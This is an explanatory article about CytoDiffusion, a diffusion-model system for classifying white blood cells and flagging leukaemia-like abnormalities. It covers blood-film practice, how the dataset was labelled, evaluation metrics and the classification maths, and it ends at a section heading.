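# CytoDiffusion: a generative AI system for classifying blood cells and flagging signs of leukaemia

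## Reading a blood film, and what CytoDiffusion adds

CytoDiffusion is a research system that sorts images of single white blood cells by type, estimates how certain each classification is, and flags cells unlike those in its training images. The images come from blood films, also called smears. To make a film, a technician spreads a drop of blood thinly on a glass slide and stains it to be examined under a microscope. Haematologists, the doctors who specialise in blood, use films to help diagnose leukaemia and many other disorders. CytoDiffusion's developers adapted the design of image generators such as DALL-E to classify pictures instead of making them.

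A team led from the University of Cambridge, University College London and Queen Mary University of London posted the work as a preprint on 16 August 2024. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version, *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* by Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), on 19 November 2025. The University of Cambridge issued its press release, *AI tool spots blood cell abnormalities missed by doctors* (2025), the same day. Many readers first saw the result in January 2026, when news sites recirculated the release. The Pathologist's *Smarter Digital Morphology Triage* (2026) still described the study as new on 30 January, ten weeks after publication.

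### How a film is made, and what is on it

To make a film, a technician puts a drop of blood on one slide, touches it with the edge of a second slide held at 30 to 45 degrees, and draws the blood out into a thin wedge. The technician then dries the film, fixes it in alcohol and stains it, usually with a Romanowsky dye mixture, which colours a cell's nucleus and granules differently. Readers examine the part of the wedge where the cells lie in a single layer. Laboratories tend to use their own staining recipes, and *A review of microscopic analysis of blood cells for disease detection* warns that technicians, doctors and machine learning tools may all have trouble applying what they learned in one laboratory to another.

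Most cells on a film are red cells, which in a healthy adult have no nucleus. The white cells come in five main types. Neutrophils, the most common in adults, have a nucleus divided into lobes. In band neutrophils, a younger form, the nucleus is still a curved strip. Lymphocytes have a round nucleus that fills most of the cell. Monocytes are larger, with a folded nucleus and often small clear bubbles in the surrounding cytoplasm. Eosinophils are full of large orange-red granules, and basophils, the rarest, have dark granules that can hide the nucleus.

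White cells mature in the bone marrow. A blast is an immature blood cell that normally stays there, so its presence in the blood can indicate leukaemia. A blast that develops into a neutrophil passes through the promyelocyte, myelocyte, metamyelocyte and band stages. An erythroblast is an immature red cell that still has its nucleus, which makes it easy to confuse with a small white cell. A healthy adult's blood should contain almost no erythroblasts.

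### The differential count and its disagreements

Reading a film usually means doing a differential count, in which the reader identifies a fixed number of white cells, often 100 or 200, and reports each type as a percentage. *Beyond the In-Practice CBC* describes a careful protocol that follows international guidelines. Two haematologists examine 200 cells, and a third gives an opinion where their results differ by more than 5%.

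Any such count is a small sample. A film holds thousands of cells, far more than a person can look at, according to a feature from the University of Cambridge's mathematicians. If one white cell in 100 is a blast, a random sample of 100 white cells will contain no blasts about 37% of the time, and a sample of 200 will contain none about 13% of the time. Software that examines more cells can reduce this error even if it recognises blasts no better than a person does.

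It would not solve the other problem: trained people give the same cells different names. In *The band count imprecision*, seven Croatian hospital laboratories each had all their haematology staff read one film. In the laboratory with the widest spread, one reader classed 12% of the white cells as band neutrophils and another classed 59%. International recommendations had already advised laboratories in 2015 to stop counting bands separately because of this kind of disagreement.

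Confusing a band with a mature neutrophil may do little harm, but observers also agree poorly on blasts, which matter more. In *WHO/ICC Classification for Myelodysplastic Neoplasms/Syndromes Performs Better for Subtype Cytomorphological Diagnosis?*, a study of marrow disorders that can progress to leukaemia, observers' estimates of the percentage of blasts in the blood had an agreement coefficient of only 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. They agreed least on films with 2 to 4% blasts. In a count of 100 cells, that is two to four cells, so one disputed cell changes the result.

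*Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of expert disagreement. Fifteen morphologists, who specialise in cell appearance, classified 19,174 cells from 104 films, and three senior experts set the reference answers. The morphologists scored between 84.76% and 97.58%. All of them did well on normal cells, but immature cells were much harder to classify. None of the 75 promyelocytes, which are an immature stage, received the same name from all fifteen morphologists and the commercial analyser under test.

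Xu and colleagues trace this to the cells themselves. Granules often cover the nucleus and change character as the cell matures, and maturation is continuous, with no sharp line between named stages. One cell had an oval nucleus half hidden by granules. The reference panel and nine morphologists called it a myelocyte, while six morphologists and the analyser called it a promyelocyte. Accuracy on such a cell means agreement with the three senior colleagues on the panel, and a program trained on expert labels picks up the experts' habits as well as their knowledge. Any claim that a machine beats the experts has to account for the fact that experts also supplied the reference labels.

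### The analysers that laboratories already use

Software has been sorting blood cells for decades. US rules have recognised the "automated cell-locating device" since 1980. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines it as a device that finds blood cells on a film for an operator to identify and classify, and places it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one widely studied model, the DM96 from the Swedish company CellaVision, on 10 February 2004, according to a record republished by Innolitics (2004). A survey cited in *How Reproducible Is the Data from Sysmex DI-60 in Leukopenic Samples?* found that CellaVision's machines and the Sysmex DI-60 were the most common in clinical laboratories.

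The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (2020) describes how laboratories use CellaVision's smaller DC-1, which the agency cleared on 16 October 2020. A cell counter typically flags a blood sample as abnormal, and the laboratory makes and stains a film. The device moves the slide under its microscope, finds the single-cell layer, scans it in a zigzag and photographs each white cell it detects, normally until it has 100. A neural network gives every cell a provisional class. A trained operator then reviews the images on screen and accepts or changes each label. Nobody can sign off the result until every cell has been verified.

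Other makers follow much the same pattern. The MC-100i, from the Chinese company Mindray, scans at low magnification to locate the cells, then photographs them at high magnification and collects 200 white cells per film, as *Artificial intelligence-assisted early screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in blood smears* describes. A clearance on 27 June 2025 added software to Scopio Labs' X100 scanners that proposes grades for red cell shape and points out clumps of platelets. The software draws a dotted line around its proposed answer, but the user must still mark a choice, according to Innolitics' *X100/X100HT with Full Field Peripheral Blood Smear (PBS) Application* (2025). Over more than twenty years, software has taken over more of the examination, but a person still makes the final decision.

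### Measuring a classifier

Sensitivity and specificity are two of the four measures that recur in this field. Suppose a film yields 100 white cells, of which 10 are blasts and 90 are normal, and a program flags 8 of the blasts and 9 of the normal cells. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cells that the program flags, which here is 8 out of 10, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of normal cells that it does not flag, which is 81 out of 90, or 0.90. Even with these fairly high values, 9 of the 17 flags are false alarms, because normal cells far outnumber blasts.

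Balanced accuracy is the average of a program's accuracy on each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Suppose a program labels every cell a neutrophil in a set of 90 neutrophils and 10 basophils. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%, even though it cannot recognise a basophil. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on neutrophils and 0% on basophils.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the user's choice of threshold, the score above which a program flags a cell as abnormal. Suppose a program gives two abnormal cells scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal cells scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 flags both abnormal cells and one normal cell. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses an abnormal cell. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal cell scores higher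 than a randomly chosen normal one. Here the abnormal cell scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

These measures show where a current analyser performs poorly. Kowald, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser*, ran 88 films from leukaemia patients through the DC-1 and compared its provisional labels with those that two laboratory medicine students gave to the same images. The two sets of labels matched on about 64% of 7,726 cells. Specificity for blasts was 71.3%, so the software labelled nearly three in ten of the other cells as blasts. It found fewer than half of the promyelocytes and myelocytes. The students' labels are a weaker reference than ideal, although the researchers did check the students' microscope work against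 that of experienced scientists. After the students corrected the software's labels, the blast counts closely tracked the experienced scientists' counts.

Mindray's analyser did far better in the study by Xu and colleagues, where it scored 95.97%, higher than all but one of the fifteen human readers. The two results are hard to compare because more than four fifths of the cells in Xu's study were normal, whereas every film that Kowald and colleagues used came from someone with leukaemia. Some of Xu's co-authors also work for Mindray. Specialists dispute how far to trust such machines with suspicious films. The International Council for Standardization in Haematology advises a check under the microscope when a reader suspects blasts. A published reply, *Digital morphology analyzers in hematology*, objects that several of the limitations the council's review lists for CellaVision's machines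 conflict with studies the review cites.

### Two kinds of classifier

Most image classifiers learn from labelled examples. The software turns an image into numbers, passes them through layers of adjustable weights and produces a score for each class. Training gradually changes the weights to bring the scores closer to the expert's label. *Deep Learning in Hematology* (Wang, 2024) explains this process for doctors. A model trained this way is discriminative, meaning that it learns only to tell the given classes apart. A generative classifier learns what each class looks like, in enough detail to produce new examples, and picks the class that best accounts for the image.

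A discriminative model trained only on neutrophils and lymphocytes can score almost perfectly using just the shape of the nucleus, which is lobed in neutrophils and round in lymphocytes. Nothing in its training pushes it to learn more. A blast also has a round nucleus, though it is usually larger than a lymphocyte and its nucleus has a finer texture. Because the model's scores for the two classes must add up to one, it may well classify a blast as a lymphocyte with great confidence. A generative classifier has to account for the whole cell. The blast's nucleus fits "neutrophil" badly, and its size and texture fit "lymphocyte" badly. The lack of a good match is a warning that the cell may belong to neither class. CytoDiffusion measures the match by adding noise to the image and checking how well it can predict that noise under each class.

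Discriminative training can also produce models that rely on shortcuts. Michael Roberts, a Cambridge researcher and one of CytoDiffusion's senior authors, gives an example from chest X-rays in another University of Cambridge feature. Some X-rays carry printed text recording whether the patient was lying down. Patients lying down tend to be sicker, so an algorithm can learn to use the text instead of the appearance of the lungs. A blood film classifier could similarly rely on the tint of one hospital's stain.

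Discriminative and generative models differ only in tendency, and the difference is easy to overstate. A discriminative model can give low-confidence scores for an unfamiliar cell, and a generative model can learn a stain's tint as readily as the shape of a nucleus. Experiments are needed to show which kind copes better with unfamiliar cells and laboratories.

### The team and what it set out to do

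CytoDiffusion came out of BloodCounts!, an international consortium led by the Cambridge mathematician Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb. The consortium originally aimed to detect outbreaks of infectious disease early. It planned to search the full blood count, a routine test that laboratories run some 3.6 billion times a year, for changes caused by infection. The machines that perform the test take thousands of measurements per sample, about 20 of which reach the patient's file. In 2021 the consortium won £1 million in pledged funding from the Trinity Challenge, a competition for tools that detect outbreaks early (NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre, *BloodCounts! Consortium wins Trinity Challenge Prize for breakthrough in infectious disease detection*, 2021).

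One of the consortium's methods uses an algorithm that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary blood counts. When the algorithm is given a kind of count it has never seen, the reconstruction fails, and this failure triggers an alert. CytoDiffusion applies a related idea to images of cells. The consortium has since taken steps to combine the two kinds of data. Cambridge CARES's *BloodCounts!* describes a project in Singapore, funded under an initiative announced in June 2026, that will train a model on raw blood count measurements supplemented by images of blood films.

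Simon Deltadahl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, is the first author of the CytoDiffusion paper. Its senior authors include Roberts, Parashkev Nachev of University College London and Suthesh Sivapalaratnam of Queen Mary. Sivapalaratnam traces his interest to his time as a junior doctor, when he read stacks of films late at night and became convinced that a machine would do the job better than he could. Deltadahl describes CytoDiffusion as a system that handles routine cells and picks out unusual ones for a person to review, and the team does not present it as a replacement for clinicians.

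The ambition for the model itself is not modest at all. The researchers wanted "superhuman fidelity, flexibility and metacognitive awareness", in words quoted by Freeman (2025), in *Generative AI model detects blood cell abnormalities*; by metacognitive awareness they mean a reliable measure of the model's own uncertainty. They argued that accuracy on familiar images is too weak a test for a medical model, and asked for five further properties:

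- It should stay accurate when the microscope, camera or stain changes.
- It should detect kinds of cell that were absent from its training images.
- It should learn from a small number of labelled examples.
- It should report its uncertainty accurately.
- It should produce output that lets a person see what a decision rests on.

The team that built CytoDiffusion also chose its tests, and proposed that future models in the field face similar ones. This is a reason to look closely at how the team ran each test. The choice of tests is hard to fault, because stains vary greatly between laboratories and the DC-1 did badly on the cells that matter most in leukaemia.

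## Collecting and labelling the cell images

Deltadahl and colleagues trained and tested CytoDiffusion on five collections of labelled cell images. Four were already public, and the team built the fifth, CytoData, from blood films at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge. Wrong labels can undermine both training and testing, because a model learns from the labels and researchers then score it against them.

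### What CytoData contains

CytoData contains 559,808 anonymised images of single cells from 2,904 slides. The images come from CellaVision equipment at one hospital, so they probably show little of the variation in staining between laboratories. Experts labelled 5,000 of them, less than 1%.

The experts sorted these 5,000 images into nine classes of blood cell and one class of artefacts. Eight of the cell classes are neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils, basophils, blasts, erythroblasts and platelets, the small cell fragments that help blood to clot. The ninth, immature granulocytes, covers the stages between a blast and a band neutrophil. Bands have no separate class. With this grouping, the experts avoid some of the hardest decisions, such as whether a cell is a myelocyte or a promyelocyte, on which readers disagreed in the study by Xu and colleagues.

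Artefacts are non-cell objects on a blood film that look like cells, such as spots of dried stain. Software that searches the film for cells can pick them up by mistake, and a classifier trained only on cell types must then label each one as a cell. Suppose the software collects 100 objects, including five specks of stain that the classifier labels as basophils. The report will show at least 5% basophils, when about 1% is normal. With an artefact class, the classifier can label the specks as artefacts so that they are left out of the count.

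People also find this boundary difficult. For *A large dataset of white blood cells containing cell locations and types* (Mousavi Kouzehkanan, Saghari and colleagues, 2022), two experts labelled most of the objects in Raabin-WBC, an Iranian collection. They often disagreed about whether an object was an artefact or the remains of a white cell that had burst as a technician made the film. They also confused burst cells with small lymphocytes.

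CytoData's classes range from 103 to 1,425 labelled images. Neutrophils make up about 60% of the white cells in normal blood, so a random sample of 5,000 white cells would contain about 3,000 of them. The labelled set has a different mix, which gives a model more examples of the rarer types than a random sample would. But in a class of 103 images, one wrong label shifts the measured accuracy by about one percentage point.

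### Six experts and 5,000 labels

Six haematology experts, with 5 to 34 years of experience in blood microscopy, each labelled 1,000 images. All six labelled the same 200 images, and each labelled another 800 alone, for a total of 5,000 different images. For every image, the expert chose a class and recorded high, moderate, low or no confidence in the choice. The team later judged the model's confidence against these ratings.

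For the 200 shared images, the majority decided the label, and the most experienced expert's label stood if the vote was tied. Voting settled only 4% of the labels. Each of the other 4,800 images was first labelled by a single expert, and each expert labelled 16% of the collection this way. If one of them tended to call large lymphocytes monocytes, no other expert's vote would correct those labels.

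More votes would make the labels more consistent but could not show that they were correct. Deltadahl and colleagues acknowledge that experts define some cell classes purely by appearance, and that no objective test can confirm them. A biopsy can check a radiologist's suspicion of a tumour, but there is no comparable test for a photograph of a cell halfway between two named stages.

Another of the public collections, described in *A high-resolution large-scale dataset of pathological and normal white blood cells* (Bodzas, Kodytek and Zidek, 2023), has the nearest thing to an outside check on its labels. Bodzas and colleagues used flow cytometry, which identifies cells by the proteins they carry, to establish whether blasts belonged to the myeloid or the lymphoid line. These are the two main branches of white cell development, and each gives rise to its own leukaemias. But flow cytometry works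 on cells suspended in liquid, so it cannot test the same cell that was photographed on a slide. It can show which line a patient's blasts belong to, but a person still has to decide by eye that a particular cell is a blast. Deltadahl and colleagues then merged the two kinds of blast into one class, so their tests do not use the distinction that flow cytometry had confirmed.

### How a diffusion model chose which labels to review

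Most images had a label from only one expert, so the team checked for mistakes. It divided the 4,800 images with a single label into three parts, trained a diffusion model on two of them, and had the model classify the third. It did this three times, holding out a different part each time, so that every image had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it. When the prediction differed from the expert's label, the team sent the image to two haematologists who had not labelled it before.

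They reviewed 816 images and changed the labels of 407, which is half of those reviewed and about 8% of all 5,000. A program that reproduced the original labels perfectly would therefore score only about 92% against the revised ones. This gap of about 8 percentage points is larger than CytoDiffusion's lead over its nearest rival on CytoData, so label quality matters a good deal when comparing the two.

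The review probably removed many mistakes, but nobody rechecked the 3,984 images on which the model and the expert agreed. If both had made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed, and a later model that repeated the mistake would be marked correct.

This can favour one model over another. Suppose 100 images have wrong labels, and models A and B are equally good. Each identifies the true class in 80 of the images and gives the wrong label in the other 20. Reviewers check only the images where A's answer differs from the label, and they correct all 80 of those labels. The 20 labels that stay wrong match A's answers, so A scores 100 out of 100. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B will match 64 of the corrected labels and 4 of the wrong ones, for a score of 68.

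The real advantage is likely to be much smaller. Different models tend to misclassify the same difficult cells, and the team trained new models for its tests instead of reusing the ones used to select the images. Still, a new diffusion model may well share more mistakes with an earlier diffusion model than a discriminative classifier does. The preprint contains no estimate of the effect. The team could have measured it by also reviewing the images where a discriminative model's prediction differed from the label, and a random sample of those where every model's prediction matched it.

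The reviewers' expectations could also have influenced their decisions. A haematologist who knows that a computer has flagged a label may be more willing to change it. Deltadahl and colleagues do not report whether the reviewers knew why they were seeing these images or could see the model's classification.

### Four public datasets

This problem affects only CytoData, because other groups labelled the remaining four collections. The table gives the number of images and classes in the version of each collection that Deltadahl and colleagues describe.

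| Dataset | Images | Classes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raabin-WBC | 16,633 | 5 | Laboratories in Tehran and Rasht, Iran; phone cameras mounted on microscopes |
| LISC | 257 | 5 | A research collection from 2011, with lower-resolution images |
| PBC | 17,092 | 8 | Hospital Clinic of Barcelona, Spain; CellaVision DM96 analyser |
| Bodzas | 16,027 | 9 | Ostrava, Czech Republic; films stained by hand, camera mounted on a microscope |

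The full Raabin-WBC collection has about 40,000 images, including artefacts, burst cells and 1,099 images that both experts marked as unrecognisable. Researchers usually work with a smaller set of the five main white cell types, for which Mousavi Kouzehkanan and colleagues kept only the cells that both experts had given the same label. Removing the cells the experts disagreed on makes the labels more reliable and the task easier. A high score on these images is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle ambiguous cells.

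Raabin-WBC has another weakness in its basophils. These cells are so rare in normal blood that the Iranian team took them from a single film, from a patient with chronic myeloid leukaemia. According to *New segmentation and feature extraction algorithm for classification of white blood cells*, the team photographed that film with a different phone and microscope from those it used for the normal films in the training set and the main test set. A model could therefore learn to recognise basophils from the look of that phone's images, much as the chest X-ray algorithm learned to use printed text. The main test set would not expose this shortcut, because its basophils come from the same film.

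*A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images* (Acevedo, Merino and colleagues, 2020) describes the PBC collection, which clinical pathologists labelled. Its smallest class has 1,199 images, more than ten times as many as CytoData's smallest. The collection has no blasts and no artefact class. Bodzas and colleagues object that collections like this one, made with automated analysers, may not capture the variety of films stained by hand. The objection also applies to CytoData, though a hospital that already owns a CellaVision machine would want a model that works on that machine's images.

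The Bodzas collection is the most useful of the four for studying leukaemia. It comes from 78 patients, 33 of whom had acute leukaemia. Its makers counted 5,091 blasts, while Deltadahl and colleagues counted 5,036. A trained person labelled the cells under an expert's supervision.

Bodzas and colleagues checked their labels in much the same way as the CytoData team. They trained a small neural network on 40% of the images and tested it on the other 60%. An expert then examined all 530 images on which the network and the label disagreed, and judged the network wrong every time. The CytoData reviewers, by contrast, changed half of the labels they examined.

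The Czech labels may be better. The Czech network was also fairly crude, working on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, so more of the disagreements may have been the network's errors. Bodzas and colleagues attribute most of its errors to artefacts in the films. They do not report whether the expert who checked the labels had also supervised the original labelling. An expert who had done so would be likely to reach the same answers again, whereas CytoData's reviewers were new to the images.

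### Was CytoDiffusion trained on half a million images?

The University of Cambridge announced that the researchers had trained CytoDiffusion on "over half a million images of blood smears" from Addenbrooke's. Freeman more carefully described CytoData as one of several datasets the team used to develop and evaluate the system.

The preprint describes only one use of the unlabelled images, which was to prepare the model for the label review. The team started with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, and continued its training on a mixture of unlabelled blood cells and pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet pictures kept the model from losing its ability to respond to class labels. This stage ran for 76,000 steps of 64 images each, or about 4.9 million images counting repeats. If half of those were blood cells, each one was used about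 four times on average. The team then trained the three review models from the resulting model.

For the classifiers whose results it reports, the team's standard method skips this stage. It starts with ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trains it directly on labelled cells. The numbers are far smaller:

- For the main test on CytoData, each model learned from about 3,000 images.
- For the matching tests on Raabin-WBC and PBC, the models learned from about 9,200 and 13,700 images.
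- In the most extreme test of learning from few examples, the model had 10 images for each of eight classes, or 80 in all.
- The largest labelled training set had about 32,000 images. The team used it for a test of image generation, and it came entirely from the Barcelona and Ostrava collections.

The press statement is therefore misleading about how many images the tested classifiers were trained on. The smaller numbers are encouraging for a hospital that wants to train its own version, since few could label even 10,000 cells. But it would be wrong to assume that CytoDiffusion can handle unusual cells because it was trained on half a million images.

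### Size and terms of release

The university also calls CytoData the largest dataset of its kind. It has far more images in total than the other public collections described here, but far fewer labelled images than several of them. *A large expert-annotated single-cell peripheral blood dataset for hematological disease diagnostics*, by Shetab Boushehri, Kazeminia and colleagues, presents more than 40,000 cells that experts at the Munich Leukemia Laboratory sorted into 18 classes. A French collection on the government's open data site, data.gouv.fr, has about 70,000 labelled images in 23 classes, with at least 1,000 in each. It draws on patients with blood diseases at several centres. Either collection would be more useful than CytoData's 5,000 labels for training an ordinary classifier. CytoData's strengths are its very large number of unlabelled images, which suits methods that can learn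 without labels, and its record of how confident the experts were.

The 2024 preprint had only a placeholder where the link to CytoData should have been. When the journal published the paper, the university said the team was making more than half a million images openly available to researchers worldwide, but it did not name a licence. Deltadahl and colleagues publish their code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but their code repository gives no terms for the images. The French collection has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse its images if they credit the source. Anyone who wants to train a commercial product on CytoData or publish corrected labels for it would first need to find out whether its terms allow that.

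## Classifying one cell with a diffusion model

CytoDiffusion classifies a cell by adding random noise to its photograph and measuring how well a neural network predicts that noise when given each cell type in turn. It then chooses the type with the smallest average error. The network is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Deltadahl and colleagues retrained on labelled cell images. CytoDiffusion also uses these errors to calculate its confidence and anomaly scores.

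### Training a network to predict noise

Training starts by compressing the image. A photograph of 360 by 360 pixels contains 388,800 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. A neural network called an encoder reduces the photograph to a grid of 45 by 45 positions with four numbers at each, or 8,100 numbers. This compressed version is called the latent, and a decoder can turn it back into a picture. Every later step works on the latent, which requires much less computation.

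The software then mixes the latent with noise:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

- z₀ is the latent of the clean photograph.
- ε is the noise, a grid of the same size whose numbers come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- t is the noise step, which runs from 1 (almost clean) to T (almost pure noise). In Stable Diffusion, T is 1,000.
- ᾱₜ is the product α₁ × α₂ × … × αₜ. Each α is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the image one step preserves, so ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows.
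- zₜ is the resulting noisy latent.

If ᾱₜ is 0.64, the formula adds 0.8 times the image to 0.6 times the noise. A latent value of 1.5 with noise of −0.5 at that position becomes 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The formula gives the result for any step directly, so the software can reach step 500 without adding noise hundreds of times.

The network receives the noisy latent zₜ, the step t and a class label c, and predicts the noise, written ε̂(zₜ, t, c). The software subtracts this prediction from the true noise, squares the differences and adds them up. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the total, and repeats the process on other images with a new t and new noise. For the main test on CytoData, the team ran 60,000 of these training steps with ten images in each. With about 3,000 training photographs, each cell appeared about 200 times, almost always with different noise.

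The label helps because predicting the noise also means predicting the cell underneath it. Suppose noise partly hides the orange-red granules of an eosinophil. Given the label "eosinophil", a well-trained network can treat the remaining orange speckle as granules and the rest as noise. But given the label "neutrophil", it will tend to treat some of the granules as noise, so its prediction will be less accurate. In the numerical example, a noise prediction of −0.4 rather than −0.5 implies a clean value of (0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8, or about 1.43, instead of the true value of 1.5.

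An image generator uses the same kind of network to make pictures. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over dozens of steps, until an image appears. Classification doesn't require a finished picture, so the software makes one prediction for each label, records the error and starts again with fresh noise.

### From noise errors to a class

The classification rule starts from Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of a class given an image to the probability of the image given the class:

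p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x)

Here x is the image and c is a class. The prior, p(c), is the probability of the class before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood, p(x | c), measures how well the class accounts for the image. The denominator, p(x), is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is most probable. Deltadahl and colleagues also give all K classes the same prior, 1/K, so the most probable class is the one with the highest likelihood.

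A diffusion model cannot calculate that likelihood directly, because it would have to add up every route by which it could turn pure noise into this particular image. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, set out the usual way round the problem. Diffusion training rests on a lower bound, a quantity that the logarithm of the likelihood can never fall below. Apart from a small term that they drop and a constant that is the same for all classes, the bound is minus the average noise-prediction error. A small error therefore stands in for a high likelihood, and the rule becomes:

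ĉ = the class c with the smallest average of wₜ · ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The double bars with the raised 2 stand for the sum of squared differences, and wₜ is a weight that depends on the noise step. The average is over many random choices of t and ε.

This derivation is only approximate, because the gap between the bound and the true likelihood may differ between classes, so the class with the best bound may not be the most likely one. The strict bound also requires specific weights, which practitioners usually replace. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, use a weight that falls steadily as the noise increases. They point out that steadily changing weights still correspond to a likelihood bound, but on slightly altered images. CytoDiffusion's weight falls and then rises again, so this argument does not cover it. The noise errors are best treated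 as scores that work well in tests, not as exact probabilities.

### The effect of equal priors

A healthy adult has roughly 60 neutrophils for every basophil. Suppose an image fits "basophil" three times as well as "neutrophil", and no other class fits at all. With equal priors, the probability of a basophil is 3/4, so CytoDiffusion would label the cell a basophil. With priors of 60 to 1 in favour of neutrophils, the odds of a basophil are 3 to 60, a probability below 5%, so in a healthy person that label would usually be wrong. Over a whole film, such decisions inflate the counts of rare types.

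Priors taken from healthy blood would cause a worse problem in a patient with leukaemia, because blasts are almost absent from healthy blood and the model would need very strong visual evidence to label a cell as a blast. No single set of priors suits both healthy people and patients with leukaemia. The proportions of cell types in CytoData's labelled images would not work either, since rare types are overrepresented there. Equal priors are reasonable for a system meant to catch abnormal cells, though they are poorly suited to producing an exact differential count.

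Class priors also affect comparisons between models. A discriminative classifier learns the class frequencies of its training set, which makes it more likely to assign doubtful cells to common types. Balanced accuracy therefore favours a model with equal priors. Rescaling a discriminative model's outputs to remove the training frequencies could probably close part of any gap.

In principle, a laboratory could restore suitable priors by adding the logarithm of each class's prior to that class's log-likelihood. But CytoDiffusion's weighted errors are not on the scale of log-likelihoods, so the laboratory would first have to use labelled cells to work out a conversion.

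Even with equal priors, the network may have learned some classes better than others. If it has learned a small class poorly, its noise errors on cells of that class will be large even with the correct label, which makes the classifier less likely to choose that label. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes MiPO, a method that addresses diffusion classifiers' tendency to do better on concepts that were common in their training data. MiPO rewards the generator for producing rare concepts well, which also improves the classification of those concepts.

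### Adapting Stable Diffusion to blood cells

Stable Diffusion normally takes a written description. A text encoder turns the words into a table of 77 rows and 768 columns, which guides the noise prediction. Deltadahl and colleagues bypass the text encoder. They represent each class by a row of numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so in a ten-class model the third class has a 1 in third place. They repeat this row 77 times and pad each copy to 768 columns to match the size of the encoder's output. The rows have no learned meaning at first, so the network has to learn each class entirely from labelled cells.

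That does little harm, because the original model learned hardly anything useful about medical images. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, with prompts such as "a benign skin lesion". Each test had two equally common classes, so guessing would score 50%. Without retraining, the model scored 48.8% on the X-rays and 39.7% on the skin lesions. After retraining, it scored 85.0% and 94.8%. Favero and colleagues call their work the first exploration of such classifiers for two-dimensional medical images, although the CytoDiffusion preprint had appeared six months earlier.

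During training, the CytoDiffusion team altered the images at random, a technique called augmentation. The software flipped each cell, rotated it by any angle, and shifted its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A blood cell has no right way up, so rotated images are equally valid examples. The colour changes imitate some of the variation between stains. The team also used Mixup, which blends two images and, in CytoDiffusion, the two class rows that the network receives. The team used much the same augmentations for the discriminative models it compared with CytoDiffusion, so these are unlikely to explain differences between the models.

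The software also flips, rotates and recolours images when it classifies them, which can damage the corners. White cells usually sit in the middle of the photograph, so the team counts noise errors only within 20 positions of the centre of the latent grid. This circle covers about 62% of the grid and keeps most neighbouring red cells and background out of the score. The network still processes the whole noisy latent, though, so a background tint can influence its predictions for the centre. Part of the outline of a very large or badly centred cell could also fall outside the circle.

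### Weighting the noise levels

Some noise steps are more useful than others for telling the classes apart. At very low noise the image is almost intact and the label adds little, while at very high noise almost nothing of the cell is left. When Li and colleagues classified photographs of pets using a single noise step, accuracy peaked around step 500 of 1,000. But they got the best results by spreading many measurements evenly over all steps.

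Deltadahl and colleagues sample steps at random and correct for differences between them with the weight wₜ. They found that the standard deviation of the errors rises and then falls as noise increases. Without a correction, the steps with the most variable errors would have too much influence on the average. The team fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to the standard deviation and used its reciprocal as the weight. With t rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the polynomial is:

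f(t) = 0.927 + 9.837t − 4.684t² + 6.019t³ − 9.340t⁴

The weight, 1/f(t), is about 1.08 at the clean end. It falls to about 0.19 a little past two thirds of the way and rises to 0.36 at pure noise.

To test this choice, the team trained a model on 20 images per class from the Barcelona collection (PBC) and classified cells with seven weightings. They tried each weighting with nine different numbers of measurements per class, from 1 to 1,000, without eliminating any classes early.

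| Weighting | Accuracy with 1,000 measurements | Mean accuracy over the nine settings |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial (used in CytoDiffusion) | 95.04% | 88.05% |
| Errors rescaled to the same mean and spread each time | 95.04% | 87.43% |
| Ranks in place of errors | 94.67% | 86.89% |
| Weights learned by logistic regression | 94.58% | 87.61% |
| Equal weights | 93.71% | 87.04% |
| Weights used in training | 93.71% | 87.04% |
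| Exponential decay | 92.87% | 86.42% |

The polynomial had the best average result and tied for first at 1,000 measurements, but its lead is small. The comparison also favoured it, because the team fitted it on validation images from the same experiment. The team reports that it worked well on other datasets without refitting, and used it for all its published results. The identical figures for equal weights and training weights may be a copying error, because the two weightings differ at low noise.

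The ranking method resembles one that Favero and colleagues prefer, in which each measurement counts as one vote for the class with the smallest error and the class with the most votes is chosen. On chest X-rays, voting beat a plain average of the errors. On blood cells, ranking also beat the plain average once there were 1,000 measurements, but the polynomial beat both. The number of measurements matters more than the weighting. The polynomial's mean accuracy over the nine settings is seven percentage points below its accuracy with 1,000 measurements.

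### Eliminating classes round by round

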